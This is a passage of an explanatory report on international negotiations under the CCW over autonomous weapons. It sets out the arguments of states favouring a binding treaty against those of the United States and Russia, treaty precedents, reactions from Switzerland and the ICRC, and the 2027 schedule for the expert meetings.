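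Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked for a quick treaty, saying that the remaining disagreements belonged in negotiations and that another round of discussion would only repeat the old arguments. Austria had warned in September that without common rules, many national interpretations could weaken the law. Supporters also argued that existing law was not written for automated targeting. ThePrint reports a related concern from the March talks, that the law places duties on people and states and may leave gaps in accountability when a machine selects the target. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, but Jurist, a legal news service, says this count includes states that are only open to negotiating such an instrument.

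In support of a non-binding document, the United States argued that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. Russia said that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for preventive bans, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Jurist reports that Russia also raised procedural objections at the conference.

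The American argument for flexibility is strong for technical details such as test methods, which could be out of date within a year. It is weaker for limits on area, time and targets, which depend little on how the software works. The 1996 protocol on mines, a treaty, even specifies failure rates. The claim that existing law is enough does not settle the matter either, because the ICRC and Sari start from the same article but disagree about when a user has to comply with it.

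A treaty has a different weakness because it binds only the states that join. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995 before any army had used them, had 111 members in May 2026. Anti-personnel mines are a less encouraging precedent. After the CCW failed to ban them, states negotiated a ban outside it in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan preferred effective rules to binding ones and stressed that states with advanced technology should take part. A protocol without them would bind Japan but not its neighbours. Such a protocol could still affect manufacturers and allies in the states that joined, and give others a standard for judging a strike.

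Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

The experts meet next from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September. They must adopt their 2028 report by consensus, so any single state that opposed a treaty in November can block a recommendation for one.
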